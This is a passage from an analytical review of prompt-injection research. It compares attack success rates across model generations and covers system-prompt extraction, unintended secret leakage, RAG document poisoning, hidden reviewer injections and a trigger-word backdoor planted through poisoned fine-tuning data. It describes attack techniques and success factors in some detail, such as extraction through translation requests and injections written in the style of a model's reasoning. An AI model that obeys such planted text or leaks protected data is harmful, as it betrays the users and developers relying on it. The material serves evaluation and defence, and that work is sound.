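The Claude 4.5 models appear to differ less in how often they take the harmful action than their attack success rates suggest. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply to the user passed the second judge 23.7% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 41.9% for Haiku. Dividing each model's success rate by its share suggests that Opus took the harmful action in about 2.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Haiku in 3.1%. These estimates are rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two judges.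 Haiku's estimated rate is about 1.5 times that of Opus, while its attack success rate is 2.6 times as high. Part of Opus's lead therefore came from replies that gave the attack away or failed the second judge for another reason. A reply that gives the attack away can alert the user, but only after the agent has acted.

Haiku also ran with thinking on, while Sonnet and Opus had it off, so the three differ in more than size.

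Fine-tuning a model specifically against injection did not guarantee a good result either. One of the 13 models, Meta's open-weight SecAlign-70B, had been trained this way. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models, which they found generally less robust than the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Size, reasoning and skill with tools

Two other benchmarks test narrower versions of the question and reach different conclusions. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2026) introduces b3, which tests an agent's underlying language model (its "backbone") apart from the software around it. Each test freezes an agent when an attack reaches the model, then checks the model's next response. Since an attack needs only one response to succeed, this removes most of the protection that incompetence gives models in longer tasks. The paper compares more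 than 30 models using attacks drawn from a crowdsourced collection of nearly 200,000. Larger models were not reliably more secure, but models that reasoned before answering tended to be.

*MCP Security Bench* (2025) found that better-performing models were more vulnerable to attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It ran 2,000 attack cases against nine models with real tools, including malicious tool descriptions and false error messages as well as injections in tool results. The paper attributes the result to the better models' skill at calling tools and following instructions. AgentDojo showed the same pattern in 2024, probably for the same reason. The nine models in *MCP Security Bench* are a very small sample, though, and a correlation across nine points has to exceed about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

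The two results are compatible if b3 mostly measures f and MCP Security Bench measures f × g across models whose g still varies. Among leading models, g is close to its ceiling for simple attacks, so the b3 result is more relevant to them.

Researchers can switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which changes what the model can do while its weights and its training against injection stay fixed. In the 2025 competition data, Zou and colleagues found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and that longer reasoning had almost no effect on o3-mini's robustness.

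Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports newer and more mixed results from tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts on each scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 5 in coding scenarios, a new and stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19.5% of attempts with thinking on and 40.3% with it off. When the agent worked a screen, the rates were 2.3% and 4.9%. The older version of Shade did slightly better with thinking on (0.30% against 0.15%), but that is a difference of about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, the stronger version also did better with thinking on, at 90.9% against 84.9% with it off. Thinking seems to help models resist attacks more often than it hurts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the attack.

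Vendor data can be mislabelled. Gray Swan discovered that in earlier system cards, runs on Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The July figures therefore don't show the effect of reasoning.

### The system cards of 2026

The models in the 2025 competition have since had several successors. When Claude Opus 4.5 was new, a single strong attack from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark broke it 4.7% of the time and 100 attempts broke it 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for competing models reached 92%. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the benchmark built from the Agent Red Teaming competition, because its models scored at or near the maximum and the test no longer distinguished between them.

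Its replacement uses attacks from Gray Swan's later competitions. The July version, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for the more capable Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark.

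The 0.6-percentage-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is too small to be meaningful, since it amounts to about a sixth of one scenario out of 28. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, scored 2.8% in the same chart. These data aren't enough to rank the three models, but the more capable model had no visible advantage.

The same card has results for Shade, measured without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. The table shows them beside the Gray Swan benchmark results, all with thinking on.

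| Model (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Shade on coding, share of attempts | Shade on screen control, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |

Sonnet is a smaller and cheaper line than Opus, and in the 4.5 generation it was easier to attack. In the fifth generation, the order depends on the test. Of the three newest models, Sonnet 5 was the easiest to break on the Gray Swan benchmark and in screen control, but the hardest in coding. In Anthropic's browser test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Taken alone, the browser result would suggest that capability makes a model much easier to attack, while the Gray Swan result would suggest that it makes a model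 harder to attack.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 have almost identical results on the Gray Swan benchmark but differ by a factor of more than 20 on coding. Some of that gap may come from the attacker, because Gray Swan trained the coding version of Shade on earlier Claude models, and its attacks may work better against Opus 4.8 than against later models. Claude Opus 4.6 also varied between settings. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in early 2026, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen with thinking on.

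The ranking of OpenAI's models depends even more clearly on the test. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, of which Sol is the most capable. On the July Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection put them in the reverse order, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The gaps in OpenAI's tests are small, and the two sets of figures measure different things, so I would trust the Gray Swan ordering more.

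The results for Terra also show that a single rate is a poor measure of resistance. OpenAI measured a rate of 3.32%, while Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded with 18.3% of single prompts.

### The September benchmark

The September card uses an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic calls its most capable model, had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 1.0%. Opus 5 was at 4.8% and Fable 5 at 6.5%. The most resistant model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's smaller and faster line, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The ranking covers none of the newest models, because the card came out two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and before Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

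Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model had not changed. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The September benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the testing conditions were different, so absolute rates from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared.

The new testing conditions create a larger difficulty for anyone interested in capability. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its classifiers for hacking and biology content switched on. When one of them flags a request, an older model answers in place of the one under test, usually Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark this hardly mattered. It happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and attacks broke the older model once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 itself four times in 5,471. (The headline figure for the most robust model on the benchmark thus rests on five successes.)

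In the Shade coding test, the results depended heavily on which model answered the requests. The older version of the attacker succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. But Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and again no attack succeeded.

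The classifier removed the requests that looked most like hacking before Fable 5.1 saw them, so the attacks that remained may have been weaker. Neither 9.3% nor zero is therefore a reliable estimate of how Fable 5.1, the most capable model, would have done against all the attacks.

The cards also tend to favour their publisher, Anthropic, which chooses which tests to report and when to retire them. It leaves out models that participants attacked in recent competitions. This is reasonable, because attacks tuned to those models would make them look worse, but it also removes comparisons that a reader might want. Rival models may have had an advantage too, because they ran on their public services, which may include safeguards that the Claude models lacked. I would use these numbers to decide what to test next, not as measurements of how secure a model is.

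### Training recipe against capability

Suppose a model's resistance R depends on its capability C and on how much training T it has had against injection:

R = βC + γT + noise

If developers tend to give their more capable models more of this training, so that T rises by δ for each unit of C, then a graph of resistance against capability has a slope of

β + γδ.

The slope can be clearly positive even if β is zero. It can also be flat when β is positive, if some developers ship very capable models with little defensive training. Researchers can measure R and C on released models, but not T, because developers rarely disclose it. Adding more released models would make the slope estimate more precise but would not separate the effect of capability from that of defensive training.

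Some comparisons hold either capability or T roughly constant. *Meta-SecAlign* changed T by fine-tuning the same Llama models, which lowered attack success for all of them, so γ is not zero. OpenAI reports a similar effect from training GPT-5.6 on attacks written by its own model, GPT-Red. One technique that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time against Sol. GPT-5.1 and Sol also differ in capability, but targeted training would be expected to produce a drop that large on a single technique.

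Evidence on β is much thinner. Turning thinking on comes closest to raising C alone, and the results were mixed. Successive releases from one developer differ in many ways besides capability, but a lack of change in resistance between them is still informative. On the July benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and its coding rate fell from 7.0% to 0.6%. If resistance depended mainly on capability, both companies' new models should have improved clearly.

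The competitions may have widened the differences between developers. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks that had succeeded on their own models and on open-weight ones, to help them improve robustness. A company that trains on these attacks could score better on the platform's next benchmark, partly because its model is better protected in general and perhaps partly because the model has become familiar with that platform's style of attack. The benchmark scores don't measure these effects separately.

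The direct test would use one training recipe at several model sizes, then vary the amount of injection training at a fixed size. *Meta-SecAlign* ruled this out as too expensive, but large developers could run it. Until one does and publishes the results, a buyer comparing two leading models can learn very little about their resistance from a gap in GPQA scores. The developer's record against injection is a better first guess, if it was measured on the kind of work the agent will do. On Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 5 would be safer than Mythos 5 for an agent that browses, but Mythos 5 would be safer for one that controls a whole screen.

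## What happens when the model only writes text?

A text-only assistant, like the travel agency's first one, does harm by giving a false or revealing answer, which takes little skill. So g is close to 1 for all but the smallest models, and results in this setting mostly reflect f.

### Translation

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) asked models to translate 817 factual questions between English and four other languages. In the attacked version, each question began with a command to answer it instead of translating it. The models came from six families that are now obsolete, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and Llama 2.

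Without the injection, larger models usually translated better. With it, GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated best from English into German or French at middling sizes, and much worse at 175B parameters. For example, when the input was a question about why veins look blue, the 350M InstructGPT answered it in English. The 1.3B and 6.7B versions produced a German question, though the 6.7B version's was garbled. The 175B version obeyed the injection and answered in fluent German. Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, translated everything, including the injected command, as a translator should. They are the same size as the 175B InstructGPT, so the difference must come from training.

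The scoring was crude because it counted any reply that ended in a question mark as a translation. Llama 2 often copied the English question unchanged and scored well, while some T5 models printed blank space and scored as if they had been hijacked. The curves for those two families are therefore weak evidence of how well the models followed instructions.

Sun and Miceli-Barone also concluded that English text distracts models more, probably because English dominates their training data. On average, the injection cut accuracy from 90.4% to 62.9% for German into English and from 73.1% to 48.6% for English into German. But accuracy was already lower for English into German without an attack, and the injection reduced it by 24.5 points, compared with 27.5 for German into English.

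### Ranking documents

Some search systems give a language model a query and a set of documents and ask it which is most relevant. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* tested two injections against such models. One replaced the task by telling the model to choose the marked document. The other redefined relevance so that the marked document would count as the most relevant. In the simplest test, a model chose between two documents, and the researchers then added an injection to the one it had rejected. The attack succeeded if the model switched its choice.

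The paper also measured the damage to a full ranking of 100 search results, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top ten. The table gives results on a standard set of web searches. The attacked score averages the results for both injections, each placed at the start or the end of a document.

| Model | Switched when task replaced | Switched when relevance redefined | nDCG@10, no attack | nDCG@10, attacked |
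|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 0.72 | 0.17 |

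Qwen-3's irregular curve comes mostly from the injection that redefines relevance, whose success rate jumps from 8% at 8B to 98% at 14B. The jump might occur because a model has to understand a new criterion before it can apply it, but that doesn't explain the 75% success rate at 0.6B.

The paper concludes that attacks damage the rankings of larger and more capable models more. Some of that is arithmetic, because a model that ranks poorly without an attack has less room to get worse. Gemma-3 1B's score did not drop because its ranking was already far worse than that of the keyword search that supplied the documents, which scored 0.51. The attacked scores for Qwen-3 all lie between 0.19 and 0.30 with no clear trend, so its larger models lost more mainly because they started higher. For Gemma-3, the attacked score falls from 0.41 at 4B to 0.16 at 12B, which is a real difference in vulnerability.

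A competent model isn't necessarily vulnerable, though. Flan-T5-XL, an older 3B model from Google, ranked slightly better than Gemma-3 4B without an attack (0.69) and no worse with one. It switched its choice in fewer than 5% of pairs. Unlike the other models, it has a separate encoder that reads the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything, and the paper suggests that this helps. However, it failed to produce valid output in one of the three ranking formats, so it is a limited replacement.

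The full-ranking test was harsher than most real attacks because every irrelevant document among the 100 carried an injection, which an attacker who owns one web page can't arrange. The paired comparisons, where only one document carries an injection, are closer to what that attacker could do.

### Reviewing scientific papers

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts, in white text on a white page, hoping that a reviewer will give the file to a chatbot. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Models rated each paper from 1 to 10. Without an injection, the average rating was 5.73 from GPT-5, 7.03 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.06 from DeepSeek-Chat (DeepSeek's V3 model).

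Zhou and colleagues first used fixed injections copied from real manuscripts. One combined a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions with a request to recommend acceptance. It raised DeepSeek's average by 2.80 points and Gemini's by 1.91, but GPT-5's by only 0.20. The request alone raised GPT-5's average by 0.82, so adding the blunt command weakened the attack on that model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 was trained to resist such recognisable commands. The fixed injection that worked best on GPT-5 (+1.24) looked like an ordinary reviewing guideline. Here too, smaller models were not always more vulnerable. The injection with the blunt command raised the average of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B by 3.54 points and that of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 1.46.

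They then let an attacking model revise the injection for up to three rounds, using the previous round's review as feedback. They tried the best injections tuned on each reviewer on the other reviewers. The table gives the gain in average rating, not an attack success rate.

| Injection tuned on | Gain on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain on DeepSeek-Chat | Gain on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.97 | +2.78 | +1.04 |
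| DeepSeek-Chat | +1.79 | +2.94 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5 | +2.09 | +2.72 | +2.23 |

Injections tuned on GPT-5 worked on all three reviewers, while those tuned on DeepSeek barely changed GPT-5's ratings. The experiment can't establish that attacks carry over from robust models to vulnerable ones but not the other way, because two other things changed along with the model used for tuning. By default, the attacking model was the same as the reviewer, so GPT-5 wrote the injections tuned on GPT-5, and it may write better ones. The amount of tuning also differed. DeepSeek already gave the starting injection an average rating of 9.90, so tuning against it stopped after 1.1 rounds on average, before the attacker had learned much. GPT-5 never gave such high ratings, so its attacker got more feedback.

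The style of the injections also matters. Most injections tuned on DeepSeek were short, overt commands, which GPT-5 resists. More than half of Gemini's first revisions gave the reviewer a role, such as an enthusiastic champion of the paper, and the injections tuned on Gemini gained a full point on GPT-5.

The attack also needs a program that extracts text from the PDF, because a model that sees only an image of the page never receives the white text. When Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek to look for injections before scoring, it found 99 of 100. DeepSeek found 24 when they told the attacking model to avoid detection.

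### Extracting the system prompt

The split between f and g has a counterpart in extraction. Let d be the probability that a model starts to disclose its system prompt and r the probability that it then reproduces the text accurately. Then

leak rate = d × r.

Larger models might leak more because either factor is higher. Greater capability should raise r, because copying a long passage exactly takes skill. It has no obvious effect on d, which depends heavily on whether the developer trained the model to keep secrets.

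Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of model size in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* They attacked Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that were trained on the same data and differ only in size. The share of prompts they recovered rose with size on every measure. But Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions or keep secrets, so the attack had little resistance to overcome.

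An analysis of the models' internals supports this reading. Liang and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier text as it writes. In three successful extractions, they found eight to ten heads that linked each word the model was writing to the same word in the hidden prompt. They did not find this pattern in three failed extractions. Six cases is a small sample, but the same heads were active for different prompts, which is consistent with a general copying mechanism.

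Tests on Llama 2 7B Chat give separate evidence about d. Liang and colleagues recovered the full prompt in 2% of cases when they asked for it openly and in 37% when they disguised the request as a harmless task. The model was the same, so most of that difference must come from its willingness to disclose.

Liang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 are harder to use. They report a full match for 79% of prompts on the March 2023 version under open requests, but a run of twelve matching tokens for only 3% of them. A reply that contained the whole prompt would contain such runs. They suggest that GPT-4 rephrased its prompts, but a rephrased prompt shouldn't count as a full match. These figures only weakly support their broader claim that larger models leak more.

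Attackers can also search for extraction queries automatically. PLeak (Hui et al., 2024) does this with sample system prompts and a stand-in model whose weights the attacker has. It adjusts a query until the stand-in repeats the first few words of each sample, then lengthens the passage step by step until the stand-in repeats whole prompts. The attacker then sends the query to an application whose model and system prompt are both unknown. This can work because the query is tuned to make models repeat their prompts in general, rather than to extract one particular prompt. It also depends on the unknown model responding much as the stand-in did.

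### Nevan: one secret, 363 models

The broadest recent test is Nevan, an audit that Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) describe in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. It covered the 363 models available on 6 October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model's system prompt contained the same random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model counted as captured only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

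The agent captured 296 models and failed on 50. The other 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. Most captures took a single message. The most productive techniques asked for what looked like ordinary text work, such as translating the instructions into French (116 first captures) or rewriting them in simpler English (67). The agent tried French first, and each model left the queue once captured, so the counts don't show that French works better than other languages.

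Even Llama 3.2 1B copied the 16 characters, so in this test r is close to 1 for nearly every model and the result depends almost entirely on d. Serpa and colleagues did not analyse size, but their list does not suggest that larger models are more willing to disclose. The agent captured a Qwen 3.8 model listed at 2.4 trillion parameters and failed on Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is listed at 30 billion.

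The agent failed to get the code from most of the newest models from the leading companies, including every GPT-6 model in the catalogue, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It did get the code from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Resistance did not improve steadily from one version to the next. The agent failed on GPT-5, succeeded on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and failed again on GPT-5.5.

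Holding out against these attacks is only limited evidence that a model is robust. The researcher and the agent tried about 2,700 further conversations on the hardest models and captured only one more, so those models were tested heavily. But the attacker was one fixed agent, and a better one might have done more. The scoring also missed partial or encoded leaks. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and if hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, models that reason at length had less room to leak. The secret was a meaningless code, and a model might guard a password or a patient's record more carefully.

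A capture is much firmer evidence because it proves that at least one conversation can extract the secret. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules in ordinary software outside the model.

### Leaks that nobody asked for

A model can refuse every request for a secret and still reveal it in other text it writes. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and guessed which one had been written with a given word in mind. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

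Although the secret word never appeared in any story, the guesser was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret word was "violin", Sonnet wrote about an old stringed instrument and its bow. Writing a story involves many small choices, such as the setting or the hero's job, and the word in the model's input influences some of them.

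A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme connected with the word, pushed the guesser's accuracy well below 50% for six of the seven models. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man throwing plates and driving too fast. The guesser was right only 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, so reversing every answer would have been right 91.2% of the time. A score far below 50% is therefore also a leak, and only a score near 50% suggests that the text carries no usable clue.

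Short jokes did score near 50%, because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a repeated joke gives no information about which word the model is hiding.

Holtzman and West also found that leakage rises steeply with model size. The guesser did no better than chance on stories by Llama models of 3B and 8B parameters, but was right 84% of the time at 70B. For Gemma 3, it was right 59% of the time at 4B and 83% to 84% at 12B and 27B. By default, though, the same model wrote the stories and did the guessing, so a small model may score 50% because it misses the clues in its own stories rather than because it left none. The choice of guesser clearly matters: Opus was right on 87% of DeepSeek V3.2's stories, while DeepSeek was right on 78% of its own. Having a strong model guess from the small models' stories would settle the question.

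Numbers leak in a similar way. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight models a secret number to protect, then asked them for ordinary things, such as a list of random numbers. All eight refused every direct request for the secret, but many avoided it in their lists, and an observer can notice its absence.

Suppose a model picks two-digit numbers at random from the 100 possibilities, choosing each equally often except the secret one, which it never writes. After 1,000 numbers, each of the others should appear about ten times. The chance that a particular one is missing by luck is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the only missing number is almost certainly the secret. Real models don't pick evenly, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small models to recognise how each target's lists change with its secret. With the best combination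 of request and decoder, they recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini.

They measure the avoidance as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number and P(uniform) is how often it would do so by chance. A value of 1 means that the model never writes it, and 0 means that it treats the secret like any other number. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano suppressed little, and for secrets of four digits or more the decoders did no better than chance on them. These models look safe because they do not avoid the number, not because they hide it better.

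Stricter privacy instructions made the secret number easier to recover from Opus. The decoders got 5.4% of digits right after a one-line request for privacy, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 64.3% after a long, emphatic policy. Gemini suppressed the number almost completely under every wording.

The same method also works on information other than numbers. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from Opus's routine writing whether a particular personal fact, such as a health condition, was in Opus's input. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it caught 14.0% of the facts, compared with 8.2% for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. The test used a single user profile, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

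Fairoze and colleagues give only thin evidence for their claim that more capable models leak more. Among the eight models, those with higher Chatbot Arena ratings wrote less varied digits, but the link loses statistical significance if either Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is left out, and digit variety is only a rough sign of leakage. Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, leaked heavily, revealing the first digit of eight-digit secrets 93% of the time. A better clue comes from OLMo 3 32B Think, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 bits at the end, while the model's size stayed the same. Most of that drop came during the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions by training it on examples of good answers.

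## What changes when the model retrieves documents?

In a RAG system, the model can follow instructions in a planted document only if the search retrieves it, and an attacker who wants to steal documents must get the search to retrieve them. A separate, much smaller model usually does the searching, so the language model's score on an injection benchmark measures only part of the attack.

### Retrieved, then obeyed

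The retriever is the part of the system that searches. The software cuts the documents into passages, and the retriever turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, the retriever turns it into an embedding too and gives the model the k passages whose embeddings are closest, often five or ten.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, write the chance that a planted document works as

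attack success rate = retrieval success × success once retrieved.

The second factor, f × g in the earlier sections, is the chance that the model follows an injection and finishes the attacker's task.

Suppose a travel agency's search retrieves a planted hotel brochure for 30% of the questions the attacker cares about, and the model obeys the brochure half the time it reads it. The attack works in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases, whereas a benchmark that pastes the brochure into the model's input would measure a 50% success rate. Now suppose the agency switches to a model that obeys only 25% of the time, but also installs a retriever that picks the brochure for 90% of those questions. The attack now works in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, more often than before, even though the new model is half as likely to obey the brochure when it reads it.

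An agent may search several times for one task, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that every search is a new opportunity to encounter planted text. If each of three independent searches had a 30% chance of returning the brochure, the agent would read it at least once 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower because searches for one task tend to resemble each other.

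It can be easy for an attacker to add a document to the collection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of a product review and a support ticket, and notes that a filter which inspects only the user's message misses the planted text.

An attacker has to design a malicious document to be both retrieved and obeyed. *CleanBase* (2026) describes how an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, divides each document into a part that matches the expected question and a part that sways the answer. These two aims can interfere with each other. When Song and colleagues added persuasive text to their attack documents, the search selected them for 89% of questions, compared with 99% for plainer documents. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests the search first and then the whole system, and reports that a single optimised text, once retrieved,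 can consistently hijack the system. If that holds widely, getting the text retrieved is the harder step for the attacker.

### Copying out the collection

To extract the documents, an attacker needs a question that retrieves the right passages and an instruction that makes the model copy them.

Early evidence suggested that larger models leak more. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, built a collection of 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models had probably not seen in training. They sent each model 230 questions, each with an instruction to copy all the preceding text. They scored the copies with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the original reappears in the same order.

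For Llama 2 Chat, the score rose from 80.4 at 7B to 83.6 at 13B and 89.6 at 70B. The pattern was weaker across families. SOLAR, a 10.7B model, scored only 46.1, and Platypus2 at 70B scored 83.4, no better than Llama 2 Chat at 13B. Instruction tuning mattered far more than size, raising the score by an average of 66 points in the four models tested before and after it.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues also attacked customised versions of ChatGPT in March 2024. All 25 that they picked at random leaked file contents within two queries. With 100 queries, they copied 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). More text leaked from the larger collection, and the main limit was probably how much text 100 searches could retrieve.

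A later comparison shows that such results depend heavily on how readily the model follows the instruction. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, ran three published injection attacks on medical question-answering systems. The attacks succeeded at most 1.0% of the time against Google's Gemma 2B, and between 9.2% and 73.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest and highest Llama rates came from the same set of questions, so changing the injection alone produced an eightfold difference.

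Companies often fine-tune the model in a RAG system for its task, and this usually reduced leakage. On that same set, fine-tuning cut leakage under the strongest attack on Llama from 73.2% to 39.6%, but raised it under another attack from 36.2% to 50.0%.

Gemma's near-zero extraction rate under plain injection is a poor guarantee of safety. Peng and colleagues poisoned 5% of its fine-tuning data to teach it to copy out its documents whenever a question contained a trigger word. Extraction then succeeded 94.1% of the time on average. An attacker would need access to the training data to do this. But a 2B model is evidently big enough to copy documents, so the low rate under plain injection came from not responding to the request.

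*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) scores retrieval and copying separately for six attacks and four defences. The document collections contained medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. The retrieval score is the number of different documents an attack retrieves divided by the total number retrieved, so an attack that keeps retrieving the same documents scores badly.

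DGEA, the best attack on this measure, scored 60.9%. It aims each query at an embedding far from anything it has already extracted. An attack called IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions without asking the model to copy anything, scored 24.5%. The models answered its questions in their own words, so it also obtained very little verbatim text.

The defences reversed part of that ranking. A similarity threshold, which discards passages that are not similar enough to the query, cut DGEA's retrieval score to 24.0% because DGEA's strange queries resemble nothing in the collection. IKEA's score rose to 31.3%, probably because the threshold removed some of its repeats. Using a language model to reject queries that look like extraction blocked most attacks but not IKEA. Telling the model to summarise its passages worked well against copying. On a Vietnamese medical collection, it cut one attack's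 word-overlap score from 100 to 4.2. None of the four defences stopped every attack, and a similarity threshold strict enough to stop nearly all of them also discarded passages that honest users needed.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues also compared the models that write the answers, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reproduced more text than Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when the attack included an explicit command to copy. They attribute this to better instruction following. The finding agrees with the 2024 result, but the models differ in developer as well as size, and all four are old. The attack was less successful when it also told the model to disregard earlier instructions, much as a blunt command weakened the injections that Zhou and colleagues tried on GPT-5's paper reviews.

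Newer models may be less likely to copy text from their context, since most leading ones now refuse to recite a secret from their system prompt. Retrieved documents are harder to protect, though, because the model has to use their contents to answer.

### False content and injected commands

A planted document can contain a command, such as an order to recommend one hotel whatever the user asks. It can also contain a false claim, such as that a rival hotel has closed for the season. Only the command is prompt injection. A model that treated retrieved text purely as information would ignore the command, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

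Song and colleagues tested both kinds on 100 questions from a collection of web passages. For each question, they planted one document among the five the model would read. They compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version of Qwen 7B trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Planted document | Qwen2.5 7B, overall success | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the context and give the attacker's answer | 65% | 32% |
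| False passage supporting the attacker's answer | 58% | 51% |
| False answer written in the style of the model's reasoning | 56% | 61% |

The search selected each kind of document equally often for both models, so all of the change comes from the second step. Reasoning halved the command's success rate. The changes in the other two rows are small enough to be chance, which can produce a difference of up to about 14 points with 100 questions.

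The attack that imitates a model's reasoning succeeded, which fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that a model can mistake text in the style of its own reasoning for its own reasoning. Song and colleagues claim that the attack works better on reasoning models than on ordinary ones, but this needs a larger test.

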